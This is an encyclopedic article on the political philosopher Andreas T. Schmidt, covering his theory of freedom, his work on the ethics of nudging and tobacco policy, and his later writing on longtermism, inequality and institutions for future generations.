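# Andreas T. Schmidt: his career, his philosophy of freedom and his work on longtermism

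## Education, posts and his account of freedom

Andreas T. Schmidt is a political philosopher and Professor of Moral and Political Philosophy at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. Other philosophers read him mainly for his work on what makes a person free or unfree to do something, how to combine these freedoms into a measure of her overall freedom, and how a society should distribute freedom. He has applied his answers to public policy, including tobacco control and nudging (steering people's choices by changing how options are presented). Since about 2021, he has also applied them to what institutions owe people in the distant future.

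Much of this goes back to *Freedom and its Distribution*, Schmidt's doctoral (DPhil) thesis at Christ Church, Oxford. He submitted it in August 2013, though his later papers cite it as 2014. His supervisors were the moral philosopher John Broome and the political theorist David Miller, whose account of unfreedom the thesis criticises.

From Oxford he went to Princeton, where he was a research associate in Values and Public Policy, according to *Dr. A. T. (Andreas) Schmidt*, a profile from SCOOP, a Dutch research programme on cooperation. He was there by 2015, when he listed Princeton's Center for Human Values and its school of public affairs as his affiliations on an article about the freedom of animals. In 2012 Princeton had advertised a post of this kind for people trained in moral philosophy, political theory or normative economics who would work on the ethics of public policy, which describes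 fairly well what Schmidt has done since.

At Groningen he rose from assistant to associate professor, and as associate professor he directed the master's degree in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE). He was a full professor by October 2024, the date of his university staff page, *A.T. (Andreas) Schmidt, Prof*. By September 2025 he was also director of the university's Centre for PPE, according to the university's *Members* page. The centre connects researchers from different faculties whose work crosses the three subjects. Schmidt is writing a book on political philosophy and the very long-term future of humanity. The papers the university lists for 2025 and 2026 deal with future people's freedom, whether people have too much choice, and consequentialism, the view that acts or institutions should be judged by how good their outcomes are.

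### Liberal, republican and libertarian freedom

Schmidt writes about socio-political freedom, the kind at stake in arguments over prisons, taxes and borders. He sets aside free will and the question of whether a person's desires are authentically her own. He sees little value in the field's best-known distinction, Isaiah Berlin's 1958 contrast between negative freedom (nobody interferes with me) and positive freedom (I am my own master). Philosophers have variously used "positive freedom" to mean the ability to act, citizenship in a self-governing republic, or a life ruled by rational desire, so he drops the term in his thesis to avoid confusion.

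He instead distinguishes between theories of freedom. On a liberal theory, freedom consists in the options open to a person, which Schmidt also calls option-freedom. Republicans object that options are not enough. A slave whose kindly master never interferes may have many options, but he keeps them only as long as the master's mood lasts. Republicans consider him unfree because he lives under domination, meaning that someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with him, whether or not they ever use it. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick tie freedom to moral rights. On their view, if a landowner has a right to her garden, taxing it away infringes her freedom, but police who remove a homeless man from it do not infringe his, because he never had a right to be there.

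Schmidt sides with the liberals, particularly Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who treat freedom as a matter of degree and try to describe it without first deciding who has a right to what. The homeless man loses an option when the police arrive, and whether he ought to lose it is a separate question. This ordering matters for all of Schmidt's later work because it lets him treat freedom as one of the goods that a just society distributes, whereas Nozick treated it as a limit on what such a society may do.

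### The Ability View

Liberals disagree about when an option is open. Schmidt holds the Ability View, on which a person is free to do something if and only if she is able to do it. Her ability depends on her body and mind, her money, and whether anyone is in her way. Roughly, she is able to do something when it is probable enough that she would succeed if she tried. In his thesis, he adds that she must also be able to try, to account for a science-fiction case in which a device in someone's brain blocks every attempt before it starts. Schmidt admits that this addition makes the definition circular, and he goes on to treat ability as a basic notion.

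The rival is what he calls the Constraint View, on which a person is free to do something as long as nobody would stop her. One of his several arguments against it appeals to cases. Harry is blind, while his twin Henry can see but is otherwise much like him; surely Henry has more freedom. A man alone on an island of fifty square metres has nobody to interfere with him, yet it would be odd to call him perfectly free. A defender of the Constraint View can reply that Harry and Henry are equally free and differ only in ability, so the cases alone do little to refute the view.

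Schmidt takes a deeper argument from Kramer. Nobody would stop you from jumping from the Moon to Jupiter, or from eating the Moon. If freedom required only the absence of interference, everyone would have infinitely many freedoms, and comparing how free people are would become very hard, though Schmidt grants that infinite sets can sometimes be ranked. He also appeals to the reasons people want freedom. Having options insures them against changes in their tastes and lets them try out ways of living, as John Stuart Mill urged, and turn some down. An option that nobody blocks but that a person is unable to take serves none of these purposes.

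The Ability View has an obvious problem. Someone locked in a basement seems unfree to leave, but someone who cannot run a hundred metres in under ten seconds does not seem unfree to do so. Schmidt therefore distinguishes three conditions instead of two: a person may be free to do something, unfree to do it, or merely unable to do it. Unfreedom always implies a lack of freedom, but the reverse does not hold. He also limits unfreedom to things a person could do without the constraints that others are responsible for. A prisoner is thus unfree to walk in the park but merely unable to fly around Venus.

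### When a constraint makes someone unfree

An account of freedom therefore has to explain how the basement differs from the running track. Most philosophers have looked for a human role in the constraint, and Schmidt tests their proposals on short examples in his thesis. The constraint does not seem to need to be intended. If the wind slams a door that opens only from outside, and the janitor whose job is to check it has gone off on a private errand, the person inside seems unfree although nobody meant to trap him. Requiring only that someone's action caused the constraint counts too much as unfreedom. If a wet leaf glances off a street lamp and lands under a walker's foot, so that he slips, breaks his ankle and cannot play tennis, this test implausibly implies that the people who put up the lamp made him unfree to play. The causal test also misses some cases of unfreedom. If a rolling stone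 shuts a boy in a cave, and passers-by who know that a button at their feet would release him walk on, he is surely unfree although nobody's action trapped him.

Miller's proposal, that someone must be morally responsible for the constraint, handles all of these. Its weakness is that responsibility for leaving a constraint in place depends on what people owe one another. Libertarians and egalitarians disagree about that, so their dispute about justice also becomes a dispute about who is free.

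Schmidt published his own answer in the journal *Ethics* as "Abilities and the Sources of Unfreedom" (2016). In the summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their papers, he says that a constraint makes a person unfree if and only if someone else was morally responsible for it and it impedes an ability she would have in the best available distribution of abilities. In his thesis, the test had been whether someone could foreseeably have brought about a better distribution of freedom. Responsibility was not a separate condition there, and Schmidt insisted that his theory was not a version of the responsibility view.

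A cleaner in a rich country may be unable to afford the 60-euro train fare to see her brother. On the view that only interference by others counts, she seems free to go, because nobody bars her from the platform. The Marxist philosopher G.A. Cohen made the good point that an inspector will put her off the train if she boards without a ticket, so her lack of money does expose her to interference. On the Ability View she is not free to go, but there is a further question of whether she is unfree or merely unable.

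The responsibility condition is plausibly met. The parliament that sets wages, benefits and fares knows that some people cannot travel. No single member could change this alone, but according to the thesis, a group can impose a constraint even when no one in it could lift it by acting differently. As for the distribution, her fare would cost a thousand comfortable taxpayers six cents each, and none of them would lose a significant ability. If the best available distribution includes transfers like this one, she would be able to travel under it, and her poverty makes her unfree.

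Suppose instead that she wants to go into orbit, which costs tens of millions. Paying for her trip would take abilities away from many other people, so the best distribution would not include it, and she is merely unable to go. She is also merely unable if she wants to take the train but a flood swept away her savings an hour ago, before anyone could have foreseen it or helped, because nobody is responsible yet. On the interference view, the verdict is the same in every version, provided no one stands in her way. On Schmidt's view, she is not free in any version, but she is unfree only in the one where somebody could and should have arranged things better.

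If poverty takes away freedom, redistribution can restore it, and freedom does not conflict in principle with a fairer division of goods. Schmidt adds that a particular tax may still reduce a particular person's freedom.

I think any reader of the thesis should conclude that this only partly avoids the problem he found in Miller.

To say who is unfree, one must still rank distributions, and people rank them differently. Schmidt's defence is that they agree on a good deal. Hardly anyone would maximise total freedom regardless of who gets it, or prefer a society in which two people have 5 freedoms each to one in which they have 1,000 and 1,005. Such agreement is enough to settle the case of the boy in the cave, but not a dispute between a libertarian and a social democrat over subsidised train fares. The theory does narrow the disagreement to one good, since only abilities enter the ranking,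 and the disagreement does not affect who is free, which depends on ability alone.

Prison is a harder case for this account, because most theorists want to call a prisoner unfree even when the sentence is just. Schmidt points out that imprisonment usually makes the distribution of freedom worse, because the prisoner loses so much. But a man's release could take more ability from his victims than it gave him. If he would stay in his cell under the best available distribution, then on a literal reading of the 2016 conditions he is merely unable to leave rather than unfree to leave, which is hard to accept.

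### Measuring overall freedom

Calling one distribution of freedom better than another assumes that one can compare how free people are in total. Judging policy requires the same comparison. In *Freedom in Political Philosophy* (2022), his survey of the field for the Oxford Research Encyclopedias, Schmidt observes that most laws add some specific freedoms and remove others. A list of what a law forbids therefore does not show whether it leaves people freer.

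In 1990, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu set out the simplest measure of freedom, on which one set of options gives at least as much freedom as another if it has at least as many members. The result depends on what counts as one option, which the measure does not specify. Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, remarks that two different wine cellars give a person more freedom than two bottles of wine. If each cellar and each loose bottle counts as one option, the two sets tie. If each bottle counts and each cellar holds 500, the cellars offer 1,000 options and the loose bottles two. If each kind of wine counts, and both cellars hold only the same Riesling while the loose bottles are a red and a white, the cellars offer one option and the loose bottles two.

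Counting options also leaves out how good they are, so two sound bottles count the same as two that have turned to vinegar. Schmidt, like most writers on the subject, thinks the measure must include quality, so that a better option adds more to overall freedom. If a sound bottle has a weight of 1 and a spoilt one 0.1, the totals are 2 and 0.2. Weights can also break the tie between cellars and bottles: if a cellar has a weight of 50, the cellars score 100 and the bottles 2. But the count should have captured that difference without the weights. Weighting also doesn't help with the 500 identical bottles of Riesling, which would score 500 although they offer hardly more choice than one.

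Carter, who distinguishes options by the regions of space and time that a person's body can occupy, argues against weighting them by value when measuring freedom. The worry is that if good options count for more, a measure of freedom may become a measure of how well off people are. *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation* (2019) offers a new defence of the partly evaluative approach.

In the thesis, Schmidt proposed a hybrid measure with both quantitative and evaluative factors. In his later paper on future people, he assumes only that there is some consistent way to distinguish one option from another, that more options mean more freedom if other things are equal, and that better options contribute more. He does not say how to distinguish them or which standard of value should determine their weights, and he takes no side on whether variety matters for its own sake. These gaps matter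 little for broad comparisons, such as between a habitable planet and a ruined one, but they matter a great deal for the cleaner's train fare, where the gain and the losses are small and of different kinds.

### Cohen's prisoners

Even a perfect measure of individual freedom might not fully capture how free a society is. Cohen imagined ten prisoners in a cell, none of whom leaves. Each is free to walk out, but as soon as one does, the door locks on the other nine. The example raises the question of how free the ten are as a society.

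Most theorists of freedom are what Schmidt calls individualists, who take a society's freedom to be the sum of its members' freedom. On this view, the ten people in Cohen's locked room have ten freedoms to leave, because each of them is able to leave. People in an unlocked room would also have ten, so the sum does not reflect the lock. Cohen had workers in mind. Any one of them may be able to escape the working class by opening a small shop, but there is not room for all of them to do it, and he thought that this made them collectively unfree.

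In "Does Collective Unfreedom Matter?" (2023), Schmidt thinks the puzzle leaves two options. Either a society's freedom is more than the sum of its members' freedom, or the liberal view of freedom leaves something out. He continues to treat a society's freedom as that sum and moves beyond the liberal view.

One liberal response is to discount a freedom by the probability that other people will take it away, but in Cohen's story that probability is zero because nobody leaves. Kramer's more promising approach describes acts partly by their effects, so leaving while trapping nine others is a different option from leaving harmlessly. If the harmful option has a weight of only 0.6, the cell scores 6 and the open room 10. Schmidt finds the assumptions behind this approach plausible, but they require weighting options by value, which a liberal like Carter will not accept.

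Schmidt's own solution draws on the republican theory of freedom. Each prisoner can leave only because the other nine choose to stay, and any of them could shut her in by walking out. They hold that power over her whether or not they use it, and she holds the same power over them. The domination remains even though their power is equal; Schmidt had already argued in a 2018 paper on gun control that people can dominate one another. He argues that the total domination the prisoners suffer accounts for the difference between the cell and the open room, without assuming that the group has a freedom of its own. Cohen's workers, in his view, are likewise unfree because other people have power over their individual prospects.

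This move is striking because Schmidt's thesis has a chapter called "Freedom: Liberal not Republican". He offers the argument as one reason in favour of the republican theory, says it is not decisive by itself, and does not present it as a conversion. When he turned to future generations, he went back to option-freedom, noting that republicans usually regard it as necessary but not sufficient for being free.

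## Nudging, paternalism and tobacco policy

Many employees who would like to save for retirement never pick a pension plan, especially when there are many to choose from. If their employer enrols everyone in a plan and lets people opt out, many more end up with a pension, because people tend to stay with the default. This is a standard example of a nudge, an idea that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in their 2008 book *Nudge*. In *The ethics of nudging*, Schmidt and the Tilburg philosopher Bart Engelen (2020) treat a nudge as a deliberate change to how people encounter their options that leaves the options and their costs roughly the same. On this definition, providing information, taxes, payments and bans are not nudges.

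The default doesn't reduce the employee's option-freedom, because she can still refuse the pension. Schmidt accepts this but thinks defenders of nudging rely on the point too heavily, because many of their critics have a different worry.

### Alien control

These critics worry about who is steering people's choices. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) calls this the objection from alien control, or domination. On the republican view, a pension default could make an employee less free even if she wants a pension and can leave the plan. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued that merely authorising a government to nudge reduces its citizens' liberty.

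As with Cohen's prisoners, domination can be mutual. Schmidt's example in "Domination without Inequality?" (2018) was gun control. If neighbours all own guns and none has any say over what the others do with theirs, each is exposed to the others' power. With nudging, the worry is the more familiar one that officials may dominate citizens.

Schmidt reconstructs the critics' argument as follows. Whoever sets the defaults has power to influence people's lives. This power is alien control unless the people subject to it control it, directly or through others who act for them. They can control it only if it is transparent. But nudges, by their nature, cannot be transparent enough, so the power to nudge is alien control. Schmidt accepts every premise except the claim that nudges cannot be transparent enough.

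One argument for that claim is that a nudge stops working once people notice it. The early evidence suggested otherwise. The economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues told people that a default was steering their choices about advance directives (instructions for their future medical care), and the default worked as well as before. This makes sense if the nudge steers people toward something they want. An employee who notices the pension default and wants a pension has a good reason to stay in the plan. If she would rather have the money now, she will opt out, but the policy won't have failed, because it is meant to serve her own ends. Some people may opt out from defiance, but Schmidt expects them to be a minority. If transparency did make nudges somewhat less effective, he would accept that.

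Another argument is that people would have to notice every nudge, which is impossible. Schmidt agrees that a general announcement is not enough, because a government could announce that it will use subliminal advertising and nobody could spot an instance of it. But an absent-minded person can miss any nudge, so he borrows a more modest test from the philosopher Luc Bovens. A watchful person should be able to detect the nudge and understand the intention behind it with reasonable effort. The pension default passes easily. Schmidt adds that most nudges are easier to understand than car safety rules or the European Union's farm policy, which also shape what people can buy.

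Schmidt's comparison with farm policy does not show that nudges are clear enough. If hardly anyone can follow farm policy, it may fail the test too, and a nudge could be clearer than farm policy and still fail. Schmidt concedes that some nudges are harder to spot. A surgeon who says that ninety of a hundred patients are alive after five years will persuade more people to have the operation than one who says that ten are dead, and few patients will notice that the wording influenced them.

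Transparency is not enough either, because people can see a power clearly and still have no control over it. Schmidt illustrates control with an example from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit. A man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the sweet cupboard, and they agree that he can have it back at a day's notice. The partner interferes with what he eats but does not dominate him, because the arrangement lasts only as long as he wants it to.

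For a whole country, Schmidt follows Pettit's model of democracy, in which citizens have an equal share of influence over policy and that influence moves policy in a direction they want. This requires elections, courts and regulators that check the government, and pressure groups that question its actions. Officials must also give public reasons that are relevant to every citizen. The employee need not have voted for the default or know anything about pensions policy, as long as a group such as a trade union can contest the default for her. Schmidt thinks nudges are well suited to democratic control because they are cheap enough to set locally and easy to test.

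In February 2018, the Dutch upper house voted by 38 to 36 to register citizens as organ donors unless they opt out. Schmidt opened his summary for general readers, LSE's *The power to nudge* (2018), with this vote, which shows how a nudge can be controlled openly. Not all nudges are debated in this way. After the British government part-privatised its nudge unit, some critics saw a gap in democratic accountability. Schmidt and Engelen mention this worry and claim only that democratic control of nudging is possible.

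Schmidt replies that the same objection applies to companies, which have nudged people for decades, mostly without telling them and without any democratic control. Gyms lock optimistic customers into contracts, and internet firms set lax privacy defaults to collect personal data. If uncontrolled power is the problem, citizens have reason to want public nudges that replace or counteract private ones, along with rules about which defaults companies may use. Being able to go elsewhere gives customers little control over private nudges, because a company that loses customers seldom learns that its nudges were the reason, and it profits from nudges that get people to buy more.

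Schmidt is right that the state's nudges are not the only ones to worry about. But much of what he recommends here is ordinary regulation. For example, a law that requires strict default privacy settings nudges users by coercing companies. Someone who distrusts government nudges could support that law and still oppose an official pension default.

### Rationality

Other critics say that nudges treat people as irrational. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron wrote that he would rather become a better chooser than have someone take advantage of his thoughtlessness, even for his own good. The complaint can mean that nudges work through irrational habits of mind, or that they make people less rational.

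Schmidt rejects both versions in "Getting Real on Rationality" (2019), where he defends what he calls an ecological model of rationality. On this model, a person's way of deciding is rational to the extent that it reliably gets her what she wants, given the kind of mind she has and her kind of situation. On the traditional picture, by contrast, a rational employee choosing a pension plan compares the costs and returns of each one and picks the best. Schmidt's model allows for the fact that people have little time and attention, so a quick rule such as "stick with the default" can serve them better than long deliberation.

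Whether it is rational to stick with the default depends on who sets it. If a workplace's default pension plan serves employees' interests, accepting it is a sensible way to get a decent pension. At a gym whose contract renews automatically every year, sticking with the default costs people money. A good nudge makes people more rational by improving the match between their habits and their surroundings. Schmidt and Engelen add that governments should often prefer other policies, such as education, when these do more for people's ability to choose.

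One critic of the paper, replying in the same journal in 2020, agreed that nudges often improve people's rational agency, and even their ability to govern themselves, but denied that this amounts to treating them as rational. In 2022, another critic tested Schmidt's account with an imaginary prison canteen where the prisoners drink too little, so the staff openly spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the air. Thirst is normally a reliable guide to what the body needs, and the prisoners want to be healthy. By Schmidt's standards, the spray neither relies on irrationality nor makes anyone less rational, yet it hardly seems to treat the prisoners as rational.

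Schmidt could answer that the spray gives them no reason to drink. But the pension default may not give the employee a reason to save either. It arguably does if she takes it as advice from people who know about pensions, but it does not if she never opens the letter, and defaults work partly because many people never do.

His reply therefore answers the charge that nudges make people less rational, but it does not settle whether nudges are disrespectful. It also depends on his answer about alien control, because an employee who follows every default is rational only while the people who set the defaults are trustworthy, and she is poorly placed to notice if they stop being so.

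The 2020 survey also considers the objection that a nudged choice is not really the person's own. Schmidt and Engelen reply that it would be no more her own without the nudge, because some other arrangement of the options would have influenced her instead. They think the charge of manipulation is mostly about transparency and rationality. Some critics fear that nudging distracts governments from the social causes of problems such as obesity, but Schmidt and Engelen answer that governments can use nudges and address those causes too. They conclude that no objection defeats nudging as a whole and that people should judge nudges case by case. They are more worried about apps and social networks, where companies can test nudges on their users and machine learning may make it impossible to explain why a person saw a particular option.

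### Freedom across a lifetime

If the state makes pension saving compulsory, this is no longer a nudge, because the employee loses the option of spending the money at thirty. But she also gains options at seventy that she would not otherwise have had. Schmidt argued in his thesis that paternalism often moves freedom from one part of a person's life to another in this way, although people usually describe it as a trade of freedom for some other good, such as health or wealth.

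Schmidt's main example comes from Mill, who opposed nearly all interference with people for their own good but would not let anyone sell himself into slavery. Many readers have wondered how one can restrict someone's freedom for the sake of his freedom. Schmidt answers by distinguishing how free someone is at a given moment, counting everything he could still do immediately or later, from how free he is over a period.

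He works through a simple case in which a man has four options today, which lead to nine, seven, five and one option tomorrow. The option that leads to only one is selling himself into slavery. Counting every option on both days gives 4 + 22 = 26, and a ban on slavery contracts would cut this to 3 + 21 = 24. But tomorrow the man will have only the options that follow from today's choice. If he is equally likely to choose any of the four, his expected freedom over the two days is 4 + 22/4 = 9.5. With slavery banned, it is 3 + 21/3 = 10. The ban therefore increases his expected freedom over the two days, even though it leaves him with fewer options on the first.

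If the other three options remain equally likely, the ban increases his expected freedom only when the chance that he would sell himself into slavery is more than one in six. So concern for a person's freedom can justify paternalism, but not every restriction that protects their later options.

Schmidt also discusses how freedom should be spread over a life. He objects to the view that a life is free if it starts with plenty of options, whatever the person does with them. On that view, a boy who skips school at ten and has few options at twenty-six has as free a life as a classmate who went to university. Counting only the options a person has at the start of adulthood avoids this problem but still implies that a voluntary slave leads a free life. It also ignores that people need options later in life if their tastes change or they want to try another way of living.

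The alternatives are to maximise freedom over the whole life or to ensure that a person always has enough of it. Both would rule out the slave contract, but they could also rule out a woman's decision to enter a closed convent at twenty-five, because she also gives up most of her later options. Few people would want the state to stop her. And if only the total counts, a life with 98 options in its first half and two in its second is as free as one with 50 in each.

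In "An unresolved problem: freedom across lifetimes" (2017), Schmidt concluded that none of these rules is plausible, because none reflects all the reasons people have to value freedom. He therefore calls the problem unresolved. This creates a difficulty for both sides in debates about paternalism, since neither can appeal to freedom without saying which years of a person's life count and for how much.

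### Tobacco

Governments already use nudges against smoking, such as disturbing pictures on cigarette packets. "Endgame" proposals go much further and aim for a society without tobacco, or at least without cigarettes, if necessary through a ban. They are a difficult case for someone who wants freedom to guide policy.

A common argument for a ban is that no government would allow cigarettes if someone invented them today. In *Don't Mess With My Smokes*, Bovens (2016) quotes the actress Loni Anderson making this point. The argument assumes that withdrawing an option people have is no worse than withholding one they have never had. In a 2016 paper in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Schmidt accepted that withdrawing an option often interferes more with freedom. His thesis helps explain why, since it gives more weight to options that bear on commitments a person already has. For example,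 closing a village's only church takes more from its members than refusing permission for a church nobody has joined.

Schmidt thought that considerations of this kind carry very little weight for cigarettes, so if a government should keep them off the market in a world without them, it also has reason to work towards abolishing them in this one. Bovens made a stronger case against withdrawing existing options, according to Medical Xpress' *Freedom-based considerations for withdrawing, withholding options* (2016). The bioethicist Kayhan Parsi describes a milder kind of withdrawal in Illinois, which banned smoking in indoor public places but left cigarettes on sale. He calls this a nudge, but it is not one on Schmidt and Engelen's definition, because smokers lose an option.

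Schmidt went further in *Freedom of choice and the tobacco endgame* (2021). He argued that public health outweighs freedom in tobacco control, and that concern for freedom itself can in principle justify endgame measures, even a ban on cigarettes. He set aside empirical worries, which would include smuggling.

His account of lifetime freedom suggests how a ban could make people freer. In an invented example, an adult life lasts six decades with 100 options in each, cigarettes add one option per decade, and smoking takes away the last decade. Someone who never smokes has 606 options while cigarettes are legal and 600 under a ban. A smoker has 505 while cigarettes are legal and 600 if the ban stops her from smoking. The ban takes 6 options from the non-smoker and gives the smoker 95 more, so it increases average freedom if more than about 6 percent of people would otherwise smoke.

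The most serious difficulty is the smoker who does not want to stop. Schmidt holds that better options add more to a person's freedom. If smoking is worth twenty ordinary options to this smoker, he has 600 options in his five decades as a smoker, the same as under a ban. If it is worth more, the ban makes him less free even over his whole life.

Such smokers are not rare. In *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking*, Lund and Sæbø (2024) discuss a finding that about half of Norway's remaining smokers have little or no desire to quit, although Norway has made smoking difficult and unpopular. It is also hard to say that a ban merely helps people get what they already want, because many public health policies try to change what people want, as *Shaping people's preferences*, a later article on tobacco control, points out.

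Schmidt could reply that addiction distorts how much smokers value cigarettes, or that a man of thirty should not be able to give up the options he would have at seventy. The second reply requires a rule for weighing the man's freedom at thirty against his freedom at seventy, and in 2017 Schmidt argued that none of the available rules was plausible. The public health argument does not require such a rule. But when a smoker knows the risks and wants to continue, that argument amounts to limiting his freedom for the sake of his health, and people who reject paternalism elsewhere have no new reason to accept it here.

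## From present institutions to the distant future

Most of Schmidt's work before 2021 concerned people who are alive now. He was not convinced at first by longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *Andreas Schmidt takes the long view*, Christien Boomsma's (2022) interview for the Groningen university newspaper UKrant, he said the idea had seemed "a little far off" and "a little weird". With so many problems in the present, he found it emotionally difficult to worry about very distant people.

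Boomsma called Schmidt an effective altruist, someone who tries to do good as effectively as possible, and he gave her two reasons for changing his mind. The needs of distant people are usually compatible with those of our children and grandchildren, and he finds it exciting to follow a philosophical argument to a surprising conclusion. The first reason makes longtermism easier to accept but doesn't show that it is true. If the two groups always needed the same things, nobody would have to think about the distant one. Schmidt's example of a difference is pension funds, which matter to our grandchildren but are hardly a priority for someone thinking about people a million years from now. The argument he expects to persuade most people is that distant people can have good lives only if humanity lasts long enough for them to exist, so we should try to prevent pandemics, nuclear war and other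 catastrophes that could end it.

By then he was moving his research towards institutions that could withstand such crises, and he wanted future people to have a voice in them. A country could set up a ministry for future generations or appoint an ombudsperson, as Wales has done. Hungary and Israel each had such a post but abolished it. The Dutch parliament, whose lower house makes laws and whose upper house checks them, could also add a third chamber to check whether laws are good for future people. When Boomsma asked whether politicians would ever accept this, Schmidt replied that people had once thought it natural to give women less moral concern than men.

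Members of a third chamber would still be living people, and people born in 2300 could not remove them for doing the job badly. In his work on nudging, Schmidt held that people control a power only if they, or others acting for them, can contest it. The chamber could act for future people by contesting parliament's decisions, but only other living people could contest the chamber's decisions, and they too would have to guess what future people want.

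### The standard case

In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) set out the standard case for longtermism in three steps. First, people in the distant future matter morally. Economists often discount future income, but most philosophers think that a person's well-being should not count for less merely because she lives later. If well-being were discounted at even 1 percent a year, one death today would count for as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

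Second, there may be a great many people in the distant future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number at 100 trillion if humanity stays on Earth, or about 10,000 for every person alive today. Their estimates rise to between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>45</sup> when they allow for a small chance that humanity settles other star systems or that future minds are digital. Schmidt and Barrett treat all these figures with caution and say the argument does not need exact ones.

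Third, people alive now can sometimes predictably affect the distant future, by making extinction less likely or by setting humanity on a better course. Schmidt and Barrett add that we are probably not already doing everything we can, because future people cannot vote or buy anything. If all three steps hold, some of our actions do an enormous amount of good in expectation. Weak longtermism holds that doing this good is one of the key moral priorities of our time, while strong longtermism holds that it is the key priority. Schmidt and Barrett mostly discuss the weak version.

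Greaves and MacAskill worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. The institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its working papers included Barrett and Schmidt (2021), *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, and Schmidt discussed drafts with its work-in-progress group. He does not seem to have held a post there, since its website's publication list marks staff and research affiliates with symbols and his name has neither.

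### Does inequality matter in the long run?

Schmidt also circulated a working paper in 2021 with Daan Juijn, who was at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy when the journal version appeared. In that version, *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, Schmidt and Juijn (2023) ask whether the effects of income inequality on people's well-being give rich countries reason to reduce it. They look at the next 50 years, the next 500 to 1,000 years, and the whole future.

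Over 50 years the case is fairly simple. Doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, whatever the starting income. Raising an income from $10,000 to $20,000 therefore improves life satisfaction as much as raising one from $80,000 to $160,000, at an eighth of the cost.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that over longer periods such gains hardly matter compared with growth, because growth compounds. By his calculation, if the American economy had grown one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. Schmidt and Juijn work through an example in which each doubling of national income adds 0.1 points to average well-being. After 500 years, an economy growing at 3 percent has doubled about 21 times and one growing at 4 percent about 28 times, so people in the second are about 0.7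 points better off. If equality reduced a country's growth by one percentage point, the loss would outweigh the benefits in the long run.

Schmidt and Juijn reply that equality probably does not slow growth. The study they trust most, by Federico Cingano for the OECD (2014), covers only the organisation's mostly rich member countries. He measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. In his data, a Gini coefficient one point lower was associated with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. If that relationship were causal and permanent, lowering the coefficient by seven points would add the extra percentage point of growth in the example. But the OECD dates only from 1961, so its figures can't show what happens over 500 years. Cingano also found that earlier studies were split about evenly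 on whether inequality helps or harms growth. Schmidt and Juijn conclude only that inequality is more likely to harm growth than to help it.

Growth could also be bad for the future if it increases emissions. They cite recent research that finds that rich countries with more inequality emit more carbon, even after taking national income into account. The reasons may include competitive spending on status goods, longer working hours, and rich industries that block regulation. In poor countries, less inequality is associated with higher emissions, because people who escape poverty start to buy cars and fuel.

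When they consider the whole future, Schmidt and Juijn focus mainly on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. They compare good public institutions to a strong immune system, which helps against infections nobody has identified yet. Inequality may weaken these institutions through elite capture, when rich people and companies get the state to serve their own interests. Oil and arms companies, for example, are well organised and usually look only a few years ahead. Inequality may also reduce trust, which governments need to provide public goods such as protection against pandemics. One study found that, among countries with similar incomes, the more equal ones had fewer deaths from natural disasters. Another found a correlation of up to 0.95 in some periods between inequality and polarisation in the US House of Representatives, although Schmidt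 and Juijn accept that something else may cause both.

Good institutions may explain many of these findings. Denmark has low inequality, high trust and competent officials. If its institutions produced the equality rather than the other way round, studies of trust, disasters and polarisation could all find a benefit that equality did not cause. The arguments also support different policies. Cingano found that growth suffers when the poorest 40 percent fall behind, but found no harm from the very rich getting richer. Elite capture concerns the very rich, so a government could raise low incomes without reducing the power of oil companies.

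Schmidt and Juijn call the short-term case strong, the medium-term case slightly weaker and the long-term case somewhat speculative. They defend using weak evidence because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction and ignoring the question would be worse. Using such evidence is reasonable for deciding whether less inequality would be good or bad for the future, but a government with a limited budget could not use it to choose between spending on reducing inequality and spending on vaccines. Schmidt and Juijn do not claim that reducing inequality is the best way to help people in the distant future.

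Their argument depends entirely on the effects of inequality. In *Egalitarianism across Generations*, Schmidt (2024) argues against the view, held by many egalitarians, that inequality is also bad in itself. If it is, it should also be bad between generations, which leads to strange conclusions. Suppose the worse-off half of people alive today have a well-being of 70, and nearly everyone who lived before them had much less. Reducing their well-being to 50 would bring it closer to that of past generations, and if enough people in the past were badly off, this could make history as a whole more equal. It would help nobody, and few egalitarians would see any point in it.

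An egalitarian could answer that only inequality between contemporaries matters. Schmidt thinks this restriction is arbitrary, since people can't choose when they are born any more than they can choose where. He recommends objecting to inequality because of its effects and how it makes people treat one another.

### Why institutions?

Writers on longtermism have mostly discussed what individuals should do, such as where to donate. Schmidt and Barrett defend institutional longtermism, the view that when we evaluate institutions, we should often give significant weight to their expected long-term effects. In their working paper, *Longtermist political philosophy* (2022), they wrote that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals. In the final version, published in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, they say only that it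 may be more robust.

Part of their case is that institutions can do more. The US federal government planned to spend about 6 trillion dollars in 2022, far more than any philanthropist could. Good institutions help with most problems a society faces, and they tend to last. The US Constitution still limits what Congress can do, and many former colonies still struggle with institutions their colonisers set up. New technology might make some institutions last even longer, for better or worse.

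The rest of the case is that common objections to doing as much good as possible have less force against institutions. One objection is that an individual often makes no difference. If I stop buying chicken, farmers will probably raise just as many. Governments exist partly to solve such problems by getting everyone to act together. According to PhilPeople, a 2024 paper that Schmidt wrote alone defends consequentialism against objections based on such cases by appealing to reactive attitudes such as blame. Two other recent papers discuss how consequentialists in political philosophy should treat existing social practices and ideal theory, which describes a perfectly just society.

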